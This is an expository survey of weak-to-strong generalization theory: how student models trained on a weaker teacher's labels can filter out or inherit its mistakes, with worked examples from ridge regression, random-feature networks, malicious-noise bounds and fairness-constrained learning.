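According to the theorem, the student's error should be no higher than the value in the middle column. It was higher for all eight teachers, by 0.04 to 0.17, so the assumptions did not hold exactly. A second theorem allows for this, but its bound is loose. If the best function in the student's class has error ε, the bound rises by a multiple of √ε, so an ε of 0.01 can add a multiple of 0.1.

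The student with the lowest figure in the middle column was the best one, and Charikar and colleagues suggest using this figure to choose among students. But calculating it requires the teacher's true error, and anyone with enough true labels to measure that could test the students directly.

### From squared error to probabilities

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the theorem to classification. A form of Pythagoras's theorem also holds for Bregman divergences, a family of difference measures that includes squared distance and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between probabilities. The gain in cross-entropy is then at least the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's predictions.

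The theorem holds only for an unusual training loss, the KL divergence with the student's probabilities as the first argument. Ordinary training puts the teacher's probabilities first, and swapping the two changes the divergence. The usual classifiers, a linear layer followed by a softmax, also don't form a convex class, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted average of k such classifiers on top of the student's features. This adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

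In their experiments, GPT-2 labeled four language datasets for larger versions of itself, with k = 100. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had more misfit and lower loss. But the misfit consistently exceeded the gain, although under the theorem it should do so by no more than the error term. One reason was that even students trained on true labels couldn't represent the truth. When the researchers measured errors against the best such student instead of the true labels, the gain and the misfit agreed much more closely. The guarantee applies to the loss, so accuracy need not improve by a similar amount.

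Even under perfect conditions, the misfit can be measured only after training. The models below predict the gain before training, from quantities such as the number of labels and the amount of noise, but they apply only to much simpler learners.

### A student that supplies the missing penalty

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) studied a teacher and a student that both use ridge regression, the method used to explain much of self-distillation. The student trains only on the teacher's labels for fresh inputs. The inputs have the same variance in every direction, and the true coefficient vector is equally likely to point in any direction. If the teacher trains on n true labels with noise of variance σ², and there are d features, its best penalty is σ²d/n.

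Take 500 features, 2,000 true labels and noise as large as the signal, so that the best penalty is 0.25. If the student has unlimited pseudolabels, the formulas give these errors, where always predicting zero has an error of 1:

| Model | Penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher without regularization | 0 | 0.333 |
| Its student | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Best-tuned teacher | 0.25 | 0.236 |

The student multiplies all the teacher's weights by ¾. This removes more noise than signal, and any student penalty between 0 and 1 gives some gain. But the student still doesn't match a well-tuned teacher. Moniri and Hassani prove that if the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, no student of this kind can surpass the teacher.

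No further processing of the best-tuned teacher's labels can reduce the expected error because, under these assumptions about the truth and the noise, its prediction is already the average over all possible truths, weighted by their probability given the data. If a teacher's penalty is too strong, the student would have to enlarge the weights to correct it, but a ridge penalty can only shrink them.

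A student with fewer pseudolabels than features also loses some of the signal. It gains only if its penalty falls within a certain range, and for some teachers no penalty produces a gain.

### Limited data as a hidden penalty

In Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory, the student could gain without a penalty term when it had an intermediate number of pseudolabels, because limiting their number acts much like adding a penalty.

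With m pseudolabels and p features, where m is less than p, infinitely many linear functions fit the labels perfectly. The student chooses the one with the smallest weights. This is roughly the teacher's function with some of each component removed. In a direction where the inputs have variance v, the student keeps on average a fraction

v / (v + κ)

and κ takes the value at which all these fractions add up to m. The formula is the same as for ridge regression, with the number of pseudolabels setting the penalty κ.

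For example, suppose there are 100 directions with variance 1 and 900 with variance 0.01. With about 173 pseudolabels, κ is 0.1, and the student keeps 91% of what the teacher learned in each strong direction and 9% in each weak one. This helps if what the teacher learned in the weak directions is mostly noise. With many more pseudolabels, κ falls, and the student copies the noise too.

The directions need different strengths for this to work. If they are all equally strong, the expected error of the student is exactly

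(1 − m/p) × error of predicting zero + (m/p) × teacher's error

An average of the two can't be below the teacher's error unless the teacher is worse than a model that always predicts zero.

Zeinalpour and Najafi find exactly how many pseudolabels let the student gain when the variances follow a power law. Depending on the noise and on how quickly the variances fall, the student gains with any number of pseudolabels below p, only within one interval, or within two separate intervals. They then give the student more features than the teacher. Whichever is scarcer, pseudolabels or features, determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. When features are scarcer, the student needs more than a certain number of them to gain, and extra pseudolabels help rather than harm. This differs from the simple advice to limit the number of pseudolabels.

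### Different features, independent mistakes

A student can also filter out its teacher's mistakes by using different evidence. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, illustrate this with car brands. The teacher recognizes a brand from the car's overall design, which takes many features, while the student uses the logo, which takes few. Because the teacher has a limited number of noisy labels, it learns accidental associations between brands and details of design. The resulting errors are almost unrelated to the logo, so they act like independent label noise for the student.

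This is Blum and Mitchell's argument for co-training in a regression setting, and here it predicts the size of the gain. Suppose the teacher fits 100 independent features to 1,000 labels whose noise has variance 1. Each feature adds about 0.001 to the teacher's error, for a total of 0.1. The student uses 10 features, 5 of which the teacher also uses, and either set of features can represent the true function. With many pseudolabels, nearly all of the student's error comes from the 5 shared features, which contribute about 0.005. The rest of the teacher's error mostly averages out, leaving an amount proportional to the number of student features divided by the number of pseudolabels. With 10,000 pseudolabels, this adds about 0.0001.

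If all of the student's features were among the teacher's, the student would inherit an error of 0.01, which is still a large improvement. So part of the gain comes from needing fewer features and part from using different ones. The example assumes that the teacher's only problem is noise. If the teacher's features couldn't represent the truth, its labels would contain an error that more data would not reduce, and the student might learn some of that error.

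### Learning from labels close to guessing

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved that a student can become almost perfectly accurate when trained on labels from a teacher that is barely better than chance. Both models are linear classifiers with more features than training labels, and each fits its training labels exactly. The student can represent the teacher perfectly, so it could have learned to reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes.

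The student's features vary strongly along a small group of directions and weakly along very many others. The true labels depend on one of the strong directions. The teacher's features vary less along that direction, so with few true labels its classifier is mostly noise.

A classifier's accuracy in this model depends on the ratio of signal to contamination, where contamination is the part of its score that has nothing to do with the truth:

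accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan(signal/contamination)

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The teacher's labels contain a weak but consistent signal. When the student fits many of these labels, the signal accumulates along the favored direction, while the teacher's mistakes spread thinly over the other directions. This is benign overfitting, which Chatterji and Long proved for randomly or adversarially flipped labels. Wu and Sahai had to extend the theory because the wrong labels in their setting come from another classifier, whose direction mixes many features.

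The theorem describes what happens as the number of true labels, n, grows. In one setting, the student has about n² features and the teacher about n^1.4. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if the number of pseudolabels grows faster than n but more slowly than n^1.2. The theorem does not cover faster growth. In other settings, the student's accuracy stays close to chance. Simulations with 50 true labels matched both predictions, although the student's accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping.

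A student that succeeds with a given number of weak labels would also succeed with the same number of true ones. Weak labels help because there are more of them, and in some settings the student would fail with only the teacher's n true labels. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating the teacher once weak labels far outnumber features. They also argue that accuracy can approach 100% only if the truth lies along a favored direction, which pretraining would have to provide in practice.

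### Early stopping and the square of the teacher's error

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, analyzed students that gain just from being larger than their teachers, without pretraining. Each model is a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training changes only the second layer. With unlimited true labels, the teacher learns the best function its few units can represent. The student has many more units and trains on the teacher's labels by gradient descent, starting from zero.

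Measure errors so that always predicting zero has an error of 1, and let L be the teacher's error. Because the teacher has found its best fit, its function splits into two uncorrelated parts:

teacher = (1 − L) × truth + mistakes

The mistakes have an average square of L(1 − L). For a teacher with an error L of 4%, the shortfall in the truth contributes L² = 0.16% and the mistakes contribute 3.84%. A student that copied the shortfall but none of the mistakes would have an error of 0.16%.

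Early stopping can achieve this. As in other linear models, gradient descent has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of a component of strength s by time t. The table shows what happens if the truth has strength 1 and the mistakes have strength 0.001.

| Training time | Learned of the truth part | Learned of the mistakes | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.1% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 0.16% |
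| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 4.0% |

The same principle protects networks from random label flips. The new part is that a wide student is also slow to learn a narrow teacher's mistakes, even though these don't come from added noise.

Medvedev and colleagues also proved that the student's error is at least ¾ of the square of the teacher's error, which limits the gain. The limit holds for any features, including pretrained ones, and for a broad class of learning rules.

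A geometric argument explains why. The student has learned between 0% and 100% of each component of the teacher's function. It must therefore lie in the ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the teacher. The truth lies outside this ball. The distance from the truth to the center is ½√(1 + 3L) and the radius is ½√(1 − L), so

student's error ≥ ¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾L²

A teacher with an error of 50% can't bring such a student below about 19%.

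The limit applies to squared error, so it matters when the size of a prediction matters, but it puts no ceiling on the accuracy of a yes-or-no classifier. It is therefore consistent with Wu and Sahai, whose student becomes almost perfectly accurate with a nearly useless teacher. A student that learned exactly 0.04 times the truth would have a squared error of 92%, but the sign of its prediction would be right every time. Similarly, a student whose annotator flips 40% of labels at random learns 0.2 times the truth, with a squared error of 64% and perfect accuracy.

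### When the limit is reached

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out when the student's error falls as the square of the teacher's. In their model, inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the student is infinitely wide. The simplest targets are spherical harmonics, wave-like patterns on the sphere. A pattern's degree measures how fine it is, and the student learns coarse patterns first. There are about d^k independent patterns of degree k.

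In d dimensions, a teacher with d^α units can learn a target of degree k only if α is greater than k. The teacher's error is then roughly d^−(α−k). If the student's training stops at the right time, its error is roughly the square of the teacher's. With a target of degree 2, 100 dimensions and a million units, the teacher's error is about 1/100 and the student's about 1/10,000, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that certain random quantities behave like Gaussians, and its formulas closely matched simulations in up to 28 dimensions.

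The best time to stop depends on the target. A student that stops before it reaches degree k has learned almost nothing useful. If it stops at a degree between k and halfway to α, it gets the full quadratic gain. Beyond that point the gain shrinks, disappearing at degree α, where the teacher's mistakes are concentrated.

Most real targets mix patterns of several degrees, and Oliveira and Paquette give two examples in which this reduces the gain:

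- The teacher has d³ units, and a share of the target proportional to 1/d has degree 4. The teacher can't learn that part, so its error is proportional to 1/d. The best student's error is too, whenever it stops.
- The teacher has d⁵ units, and the degree-4 share is proportional to 1/d⁵. The teacher can now learn everything, and its error is proportional to 1/d³. But by the time the student has learned the degree-4 part, it has also copied some of the teacher's mistakes. Its error is proportional to 1/d⁵, short of the 1/d⁶ that a quadratic gain would give.

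If the teacher can learn every part of the target, the student is guaranteed a large gain for a range of stopping times. If the teacher can't, the student reduces the error by at most a constant factor, because it can remove the teacher's noise but can't learn from the labels what the teacher was unable to represent.

### What pretraining adds

Pretraining may teach a student something that its teacher can't represent. Moniri and Hassani model this in two ways. In their ridge model, they give the student a direction that it can use almost without penalty, as if pretraining had found it useful on related tasks. The student can beat a well-tuned teacher if this direction is close enough to the truth, but not if it is unrelated to the truth. In the example with 500 features, the best teacher's error is 0.236. By their formula, a student with unlimited pseudolabels reaches an error of 0.17 if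 its direction has a correlation of 0.89 with the truth, and 0.056 if the match is perfect. The last figure is the square of 0.236, so even perfect pretraining of this kind doesn't bring the error below the quadratic limit.

The features stay fixed in that model, as they do in nearly all the exact theories. Fine-tuning a whole network changes them, and Burns and colleagues obtained larger gains that way than by training only the last layer. Moniri and Hassani therefore also analyzed a network that learns features, using a task with an easy part and a hard part. They compare the task to conversation in an unfamiliar language, where the easy part is vocabulary, which is specific to that language, and the hard part is reasoning, which is useful in any language. The teacher learns only the easy part from its labels. The student already has the hard part from pretraining and learns the easy part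 from the teacher.

They prove that after one training step the student's features line up with both parts. They don't show that the student's predictions are more accurate, and they note that too much training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard part. Still, the model suggests how a student could escape Oliveira and Paquette's restriction, since the missing knowledge doesn't have to come through the teacher. Yao and colleagues also found that a pretrained starting point can be enough for a gain in a related model where the answer depends on a single direction in the data.

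### Whether weak teachers change scaling laws

A scaling law describes how quickly error falls as the amount of data or the size of a model grows. If error is proportional to 1/n, halving it at every n leaves the exponent unchanged, while squaring it doubles the exponent. In the random-feature model, the student's error scales as the square of its teacher's, so it falls with twice the exponent as the teacher gets wider.

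Ildiz and colleagues (2025) instead compared a student trained on an imperfect teacher's labels with the same student trained on true labels. In their linear model, a suitable teacher's labels can produce a better student than the true labels do with the same number of examples. A student with fewer examples than features can't learn the weakest parts of the true signal, which then act like noise in its labels. A teacher that leaves those parts out gives it cleaner labels. But this doesn't improve the scaling exponent. Wu and colleagues (2026) found better exponents in random-feature ridge regression when, as Zeinalpour and Najafi describe it, one chooses the number of examples and the student's width and penalty together.

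These results don't necessarily conflict, because the comparisons and the models differ. The comparison with the teacher is relevant to someone who has only a weak teacher, and the comparison with true labels is relevant to someone deciding whether to pay for them.

### The case against plain training

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about training directly on weak labels. They describe a strong language model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas. The teacher demonstrates the right concept but makes mistakes. In one example, the teacher is Falcon-7B, a small model that answers questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

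In their linear version, fine-tuning takes the student part of the way from its original function to the teacher's. If w is the weight on the teacher, the student's expected error is at least

w² × teacher's error + (1 − w)² × original error + w(1 − w) × (a term that is never negative)

If both models are biased, no choice of w makes this zero, however much data there is.

The bound rules out a perfect student but allows an improved one. Suppose the truth is (1, 0, 0), the student's other concept is (0, 1, 0), and the student starts halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5, 0). The teacher is at (0.8, 0, 0.6). The squared distance from the truth is 0.50 for the original student, 0.40 for the teacher, and 0.275 for a student that ends halfway between its starting point and the teacher.

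Somerstep and colleagues propose having the strong model rewrite the labels before training. Its prompt includes some of the teacher's answers as examples, and it infers the concept from them and answers the other questions itself. The student then trains on these new answers. In the pirate example, GPT-3.5 kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

They explain the idea with a projection onto a convex set, as in the misfit theorem. The set consists of all mixtures of the concepts the strong model already has. In the numerical example, these mixtures form the line from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and the point on it closest to the teacher is (0.9, 0.1, 0). This point has an error of 0.02, compared with the teacher's 0.40. The gain of 0.38 equals the misfit.

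The disagreement with Charikar and colleagues is mainly about what restricts the student. Their theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, and it guarantees a gain only if the student can't also represent the teacher exactly. Somerstep and colleagues let the student represent the teacher's mistakes, so plain training copies them to some extent. Wu and Sahai reply with a theorem that gives conditions under which plain training succeeds even then, but these conditions require the teacher's mistakes to be spread over many directions that have little influence on the student. In the pirate model, the mistake lies in a single direction that the student can learn as easily as the truth.

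## Systematically wrong teachers, 1993 to 2026

In the pirate example, nothing in the teacher's labels favored the right name. Learning theorists had studied an extreme version of this problem decades earlier, with an adversary in place of the teacher. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analyzed malicious noise, a model Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1985. In this model, the adversary takes over each training example with probability η. It can then choose both the input and the label, and it knows the correct rule and everything the learner has done so far.

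Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee a true error below ε once η, the fraction of examples an adversary controls, reaches ε/(1 + ε), however much data and computing time the learner has. So a learner can guarantee 90% accuracy only if the adversary controls less than about 9% of the examples.

### Two truths that produce the same data

Diochnos gives a short version of the proof that needs only two kinds of input. Suppose that 90% of photographs show a cat's face and 10% show some animal from behind. Two candidate rules both call the first kind "cat", but one calls the second kind "dog" and the other calls it "cat". The adversary controls one example in 11, and it always uses it to show the animal from behind with the wrong label. Out of every 11 examples, on average:

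- 9 show a cat's face with the label "cat"
- 1 shows the animal from behind with the right label
- 1 shows the animal from behind with the wrong label.

Whichever rule is true, the learner sees the animal from behind equally often with each label, so it can only guess. A wrong guess means a true error of 10%. An adversary that controls more than one example in 11 can achieve the same result by leaving the extra examples unchanged.

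Solving η = ε/(1 + ε) for ε gives η/(1 − η), which is slightly more than η. So in the worst case, the student's error is at least as large as the share of corrupted examples. Kearns and Li also proved that a rule with close to the fewest disagreements has error below ε if η is below ε/4 and there is enough data. If the adversary controls 2% of examples, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is between about 2% and 8%.

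Learning also takes more examples as the noise rate approaches the limit. *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* (1999) proves that if the noise rate is Δ below the limit, a learner needs at least about ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension. With ε at 10%, reducing Δ from 1 percentage point to 0.1 raises the first term from 1,000 to 100,000.

### A teacher that is always wrong about one thing

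This adversary is powerful because it chooses where the errors fall. For example, animals seen from behind make up 10% of photographs but 18% of the training examples. If the adversary controlled only the labels, and only on a randomly selected fraction of examples below one half, it would make learning no harder than random flips do.

A fixed teacher with a systematic error causes the same confusion even without an adversary. Suppose 8% of movie reviews are sarcastic praise, and a teacher labels them all positive but makes no other mistakes, so its true error is 8%. If those reviews really were positive, the same teacher would produce exactly the same labels and have no error. More labels from this teacher would not help the student tell the two cases apart.

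No training method can produce a gain in both worlds. Let a be the share of all reviews that are sarcastic and on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and let b be the share of other reviews on which they disagree. Then

gain if the teacher is wrong about sarcasm = a − b

gain if the teacher is right about sarcasm = −a − b

The two gains add up to −2b, so any improvement in one world costs at least as much in the other.

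A second teacher doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Li and Cai construct two teachers and two possible truths for a student that learns by linear regression. The inputs and both teachers' labels are the same under either truth. Under the first truth, the first teacher has a squared error of 3.25 and its student 4.25. Under the second, these errors are 11.25 and 8.25. The second teacher and its student have the same errors with the two truths swapped. The student should therefore rely more on whichever teacher has the lower error, but unlabeled data isn't enough to determine which one that is.

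It may not take many true labels to choose a good mixture of teachers. With m teachers and n true labels, Li and Cai bound the average extra error from choosing the wrong mixture by (m − 1)/n times a constant that depends on the size of the true values. If that constant is 1, 400 true labels keep the average extra error from choosing among five teachers to at most 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features the student uses.

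### Labels biased against a group

Prior knowledge can also help, even when most of the relevant labels are wrong. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied labels that are biased against one group, such as a prejudiced manager's scores for job applicants. They asked whether a fairness constraint can recover the most accurate rule for unbiased data. They recommend equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of the applicants labeled "qualified" in each group.

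Suppose group B is a quarter of all applicants and group A is the rest. The best possible rule accepts half of each group. It misjudges 20% of applicants, because the application doesn't reveal everything. The manager labels group A correctly but marks 60% of the qualified applicants in group B as unqualified.

Among the group B applicants whom the best rule would accept, 80% are qualified, but only 32% are labeled "qualified". A student that minimizes disagreement with the labels therefore rejects everyone in group B. Half of the group is qualified, so the student's error there is 50%, even though only 30% of the group's labels are wrong.

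Under the constraint, a student that rejects all of group B must also reject all of group A. Among applicants whom the best rule would accept, rejecting those in group B reduces disagreement with the labels by 68% − 32% = 36% of their number, while rejecting those in group A increases it by 80% − 20% = 60% of theirs. Group A is three times as large, so the student agrees more with the labels by keeping the best rule. Its error in group B is then 20%, which makes it 10 percentage points more accurate than the labels, where without the constraint it was 20 points less accurate.

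The general model also allows members of group B to be missing from the data. Let r be group B's share of the population, e the error of the best rule, and ν the share of qualified group B members with the wrong label. Let k₊ and k₋ be the probabilities that a qualified and an unqualified member of group B appear in the data at all. The constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2ν)k₊ − ek₋] > 0

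(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)k₋ − e(1 − 2ν)k₊] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best rule fits better than rejecting everybody, and the second that it fits better than accepting everybody. Both hold for any labeling bias below 100% if group B is at most a quarter of the population and e is below one third. With the manager's 60% bias, recovery fails once group B exceeds 62.5% of applicants. The constrained student then rejects everyone in both groups, so it does worse than it would without the constraint.

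In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also showed that the conditions are still sufficient when some applicants are harder to judge than others, as in Massart noise.

Blum and Stangl's theorem relies on strong assumptions: both groups have the same share of qualified people, the best rule is equally accurate in each, the manager's mistakes fall at random among the qualified members of group B, and data is unlimited. If the groups really differed, the constraint could force the student away from the best rule. Someone who knows that the groups are equally qualified could also recover the best rule in the example by counting each "qualified" label in group B four times. But this simpler correction can fail when applicants are missing as well as mislabeled. Demographic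 parity, a different constraint that requires equal acceptance rates, fails even when no applicants are missing.

### When the student's data differ from the teacher's

A teacher's mistakes can also harm the student more when the teacher labels unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then used it as the teacher to label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its teacher, whereas with ordinary photographs the student was more accurate.

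Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyzed a more specific difference between the two datasets. Most photographs of cows show pastures and most of camels show deserts, so a model may learn to rely on the background. They let the share of exceptions, such as a cow in a desert (the minority), differ between the teacher's training data and the data it labels for the student.

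In their model, both networks can represent the truth, but the teacher mixes animal and background more heavily in its features and so needs more data. If the teacher's and student's training sets have equal minority shares, the student always gains when it has enough pseudolabels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to gain even with unlimited pseudolabels, and the gain tends to shrink as the squared difference grows. Because the difference is squared, giving the student a larger minority share than the teacher had can also hurt, since a balanced set of photographs is less useful if the teacher can't label the unusual ones correctly.

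To reduce the damage, Liu and colleagues retrain the student with generalized cross-entropy on the examples where it is most confident. This method doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority, and it improved results across 10 pairs of models when the minority shares differed widely. Relying on confidence is risky in general, though. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a teacher's confident mistakes can badly destabilize a student when the data change.

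Jeon and colleagues instead use several teachers, because teachers that are equally good on familiar data can differ a lot on unfamiliar data. Their method first trains the student on examples where all the teachers agree. It then alternates between improving the student and giving more weight to the teachers whose labels better match the student's predictions. The most accurate teacher usually received the most weight, although the student had no true labels. They report improvements of 55% in image classification, 57% in text classification and 33% in learning preferences over the best alternative methods. However, if all the teachers share a mistake, the first step would teach it to the student, and the later steps would favor teachers that make it.

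### When the less accurate teacher is better

Jeon and colleagues found a strong correlation between the accuracy of teachers and that of their students. This suggests choosing the most accurate teacher available, but Li and Cai show that doing so can be a mistake. A student that learns by linear regression inherits only the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. If it can also represent the truth, it has no other error. Take two teachers with the following squared errors:

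| | Part the student can represent | Part it cannot | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Teacher 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Teacher 2 is much more accurate than Teacher 1, but its student's error is four times as large. Similarly, the most accurate mixture of the two teachers' labels doesn't produce the best student. If the teachers' errors are uncorrelated, that mixture gives Teacher 2 a weight of 71%, and a student trained on it has an error of 2.1. The mixture that produces the best student gives Teacher 2 a weight of only 20%, which reduces the student's error to 0.8.

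The gain is also a poor basis for choosing a teacher. A third teacher with a representable error of 5 and a further error of 20 that the student filters out would produce the largest gain but the worst student.

Li and Cai tested their theory only on artificial data. In one set of simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open how often real teachers make structured errors. Jeon and colleagues' teachers were mostly copies of one architecture with different random starting points, so they may have made similar kinds of errors in different amounts, in which case accuracy would be a good guide to their value. Accuracy is probably less reliable for comparing a keyword rule with a language model or a human expert.

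### Would a very capable student copy the mistakes?

It is unclear whether students much more capable than their teachers will reproduce their teachers' mistakes. One view is that they will, because training rewards a student for matching the labels, so it learns to model the teacher's mistakes and repeat them even when it could give the right answer. The opposing view is that a capable student has already learned enough to make the mistakes implausible, so it treats them as accidental errors.

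A Bayesian calculation makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose the student considers two explanations of its labels. Either they are the truth with random errors, or they follow the teacher's actual rule, including its mistakes. Prior knowledge favors the first explanation by some number of bits, where each bit is a factor of two in the odds. But the second predicts every label exactly, so each new label is evidence for it, worth 0.72 bits on average if the teacher is wrong 20% of the time.

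If the teacher's mistakes come from thousands of peculiarities in its weights, the student's prior might penalize them by 100,000 bits, and overcoming that penalty would take about 139,000 labels. But the prior might penalize a simple rule, such as "sarcastic praise is positive", by only 50 bits. If that rule affects 8% of reviews, each label provides 0.40 bits of evidence for it, and about 125 labels are enough.

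Both views can therefore be right, about different mistakes and different amounts of data. Prior knowledge can keep a student from learning complicated errors until it has trained on many labels, but it gives almost no protection against simple ones. With unlimited labels, the student eventually learns any error that its prior knowledge does not rule out. Greater capability can either reduce or increase copying of the teacher's mistakes. Better knowledge of the subject makes a student assign less probability to false answers, but better knowledge of the teacher makes the teacher's mistakes easier to predict. Pretraining on text that the teacher wrote, or that contains the same mistakes, would make copying easier still.

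One way to keep the student from eventually copying the teacher is to give each additional label less weight, so that all the labels together count for no more than a fixed number of bits. With a limit of 1,000 bits, the student would never adopt the complicated errors in the example, but it would still adopt the rule about sarcasm.

Neural networks are not exact Bayesian reasoners, but Burns and colleagues' experiments fit this account fairly well. The student models gained almost nothing when copying the teacher was trivial. In other cases, they often improved before they began to copy. Larger students agreed less with their teachers, which supports the second view, but the experiments covered limited data and a limited range of capability.

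Yao and colleagues prove something similar for a simple nonlinear model in which the truth, the teacher and the student are each a direction in space. Pretraining has to start the student close enough to the truth. Training on the teacher's labels then pulls the student closer as long as its distance from the truth is more than φ/μ. Here φ measures how much the teacher's bias distorts the training signal, and μ measures the strength of the pull. Within that distance, the student may stop improving. The proof guarantees the pull only if the student starts within a certain angle of the truth, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the network. In simulations, the pull worked for students that started as far as about 50 degrees away.

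This theory doesn't settle the dispute. If the teacher is also in the region where the guarantee holds, the same inequality puts it within φ/μ of the truth, so the inequality alone is no reason to expect the student to end up closer than the teacher.

### Are human mistakes learnable?

At least some human labeling mistakes follow patterns that a student could learn, since an ordinary network memorized human mistakes on CIFAR-10 more easily than random ones. Blum and Stangl cite randomized studies in which evaluators consistently gave lower scores to résumés from a disadvantaged group. Any student able to infer the group could learn that pattern.

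But a student can easily avoid learning many human mistakes. The linear classifier on DINOv2 features avoided most of the mistakes in the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, although many of those were probably slips that only one worker made. How many of the other mistakes a student learns depends on its features and training method as well as on the people who made them.

These measurements come from tasks where researchers could establish the right answers. On tasks where people can't judge the answers, nobody can yet measure how systematic human mistakes are, and agreement among experts would not settle the question.
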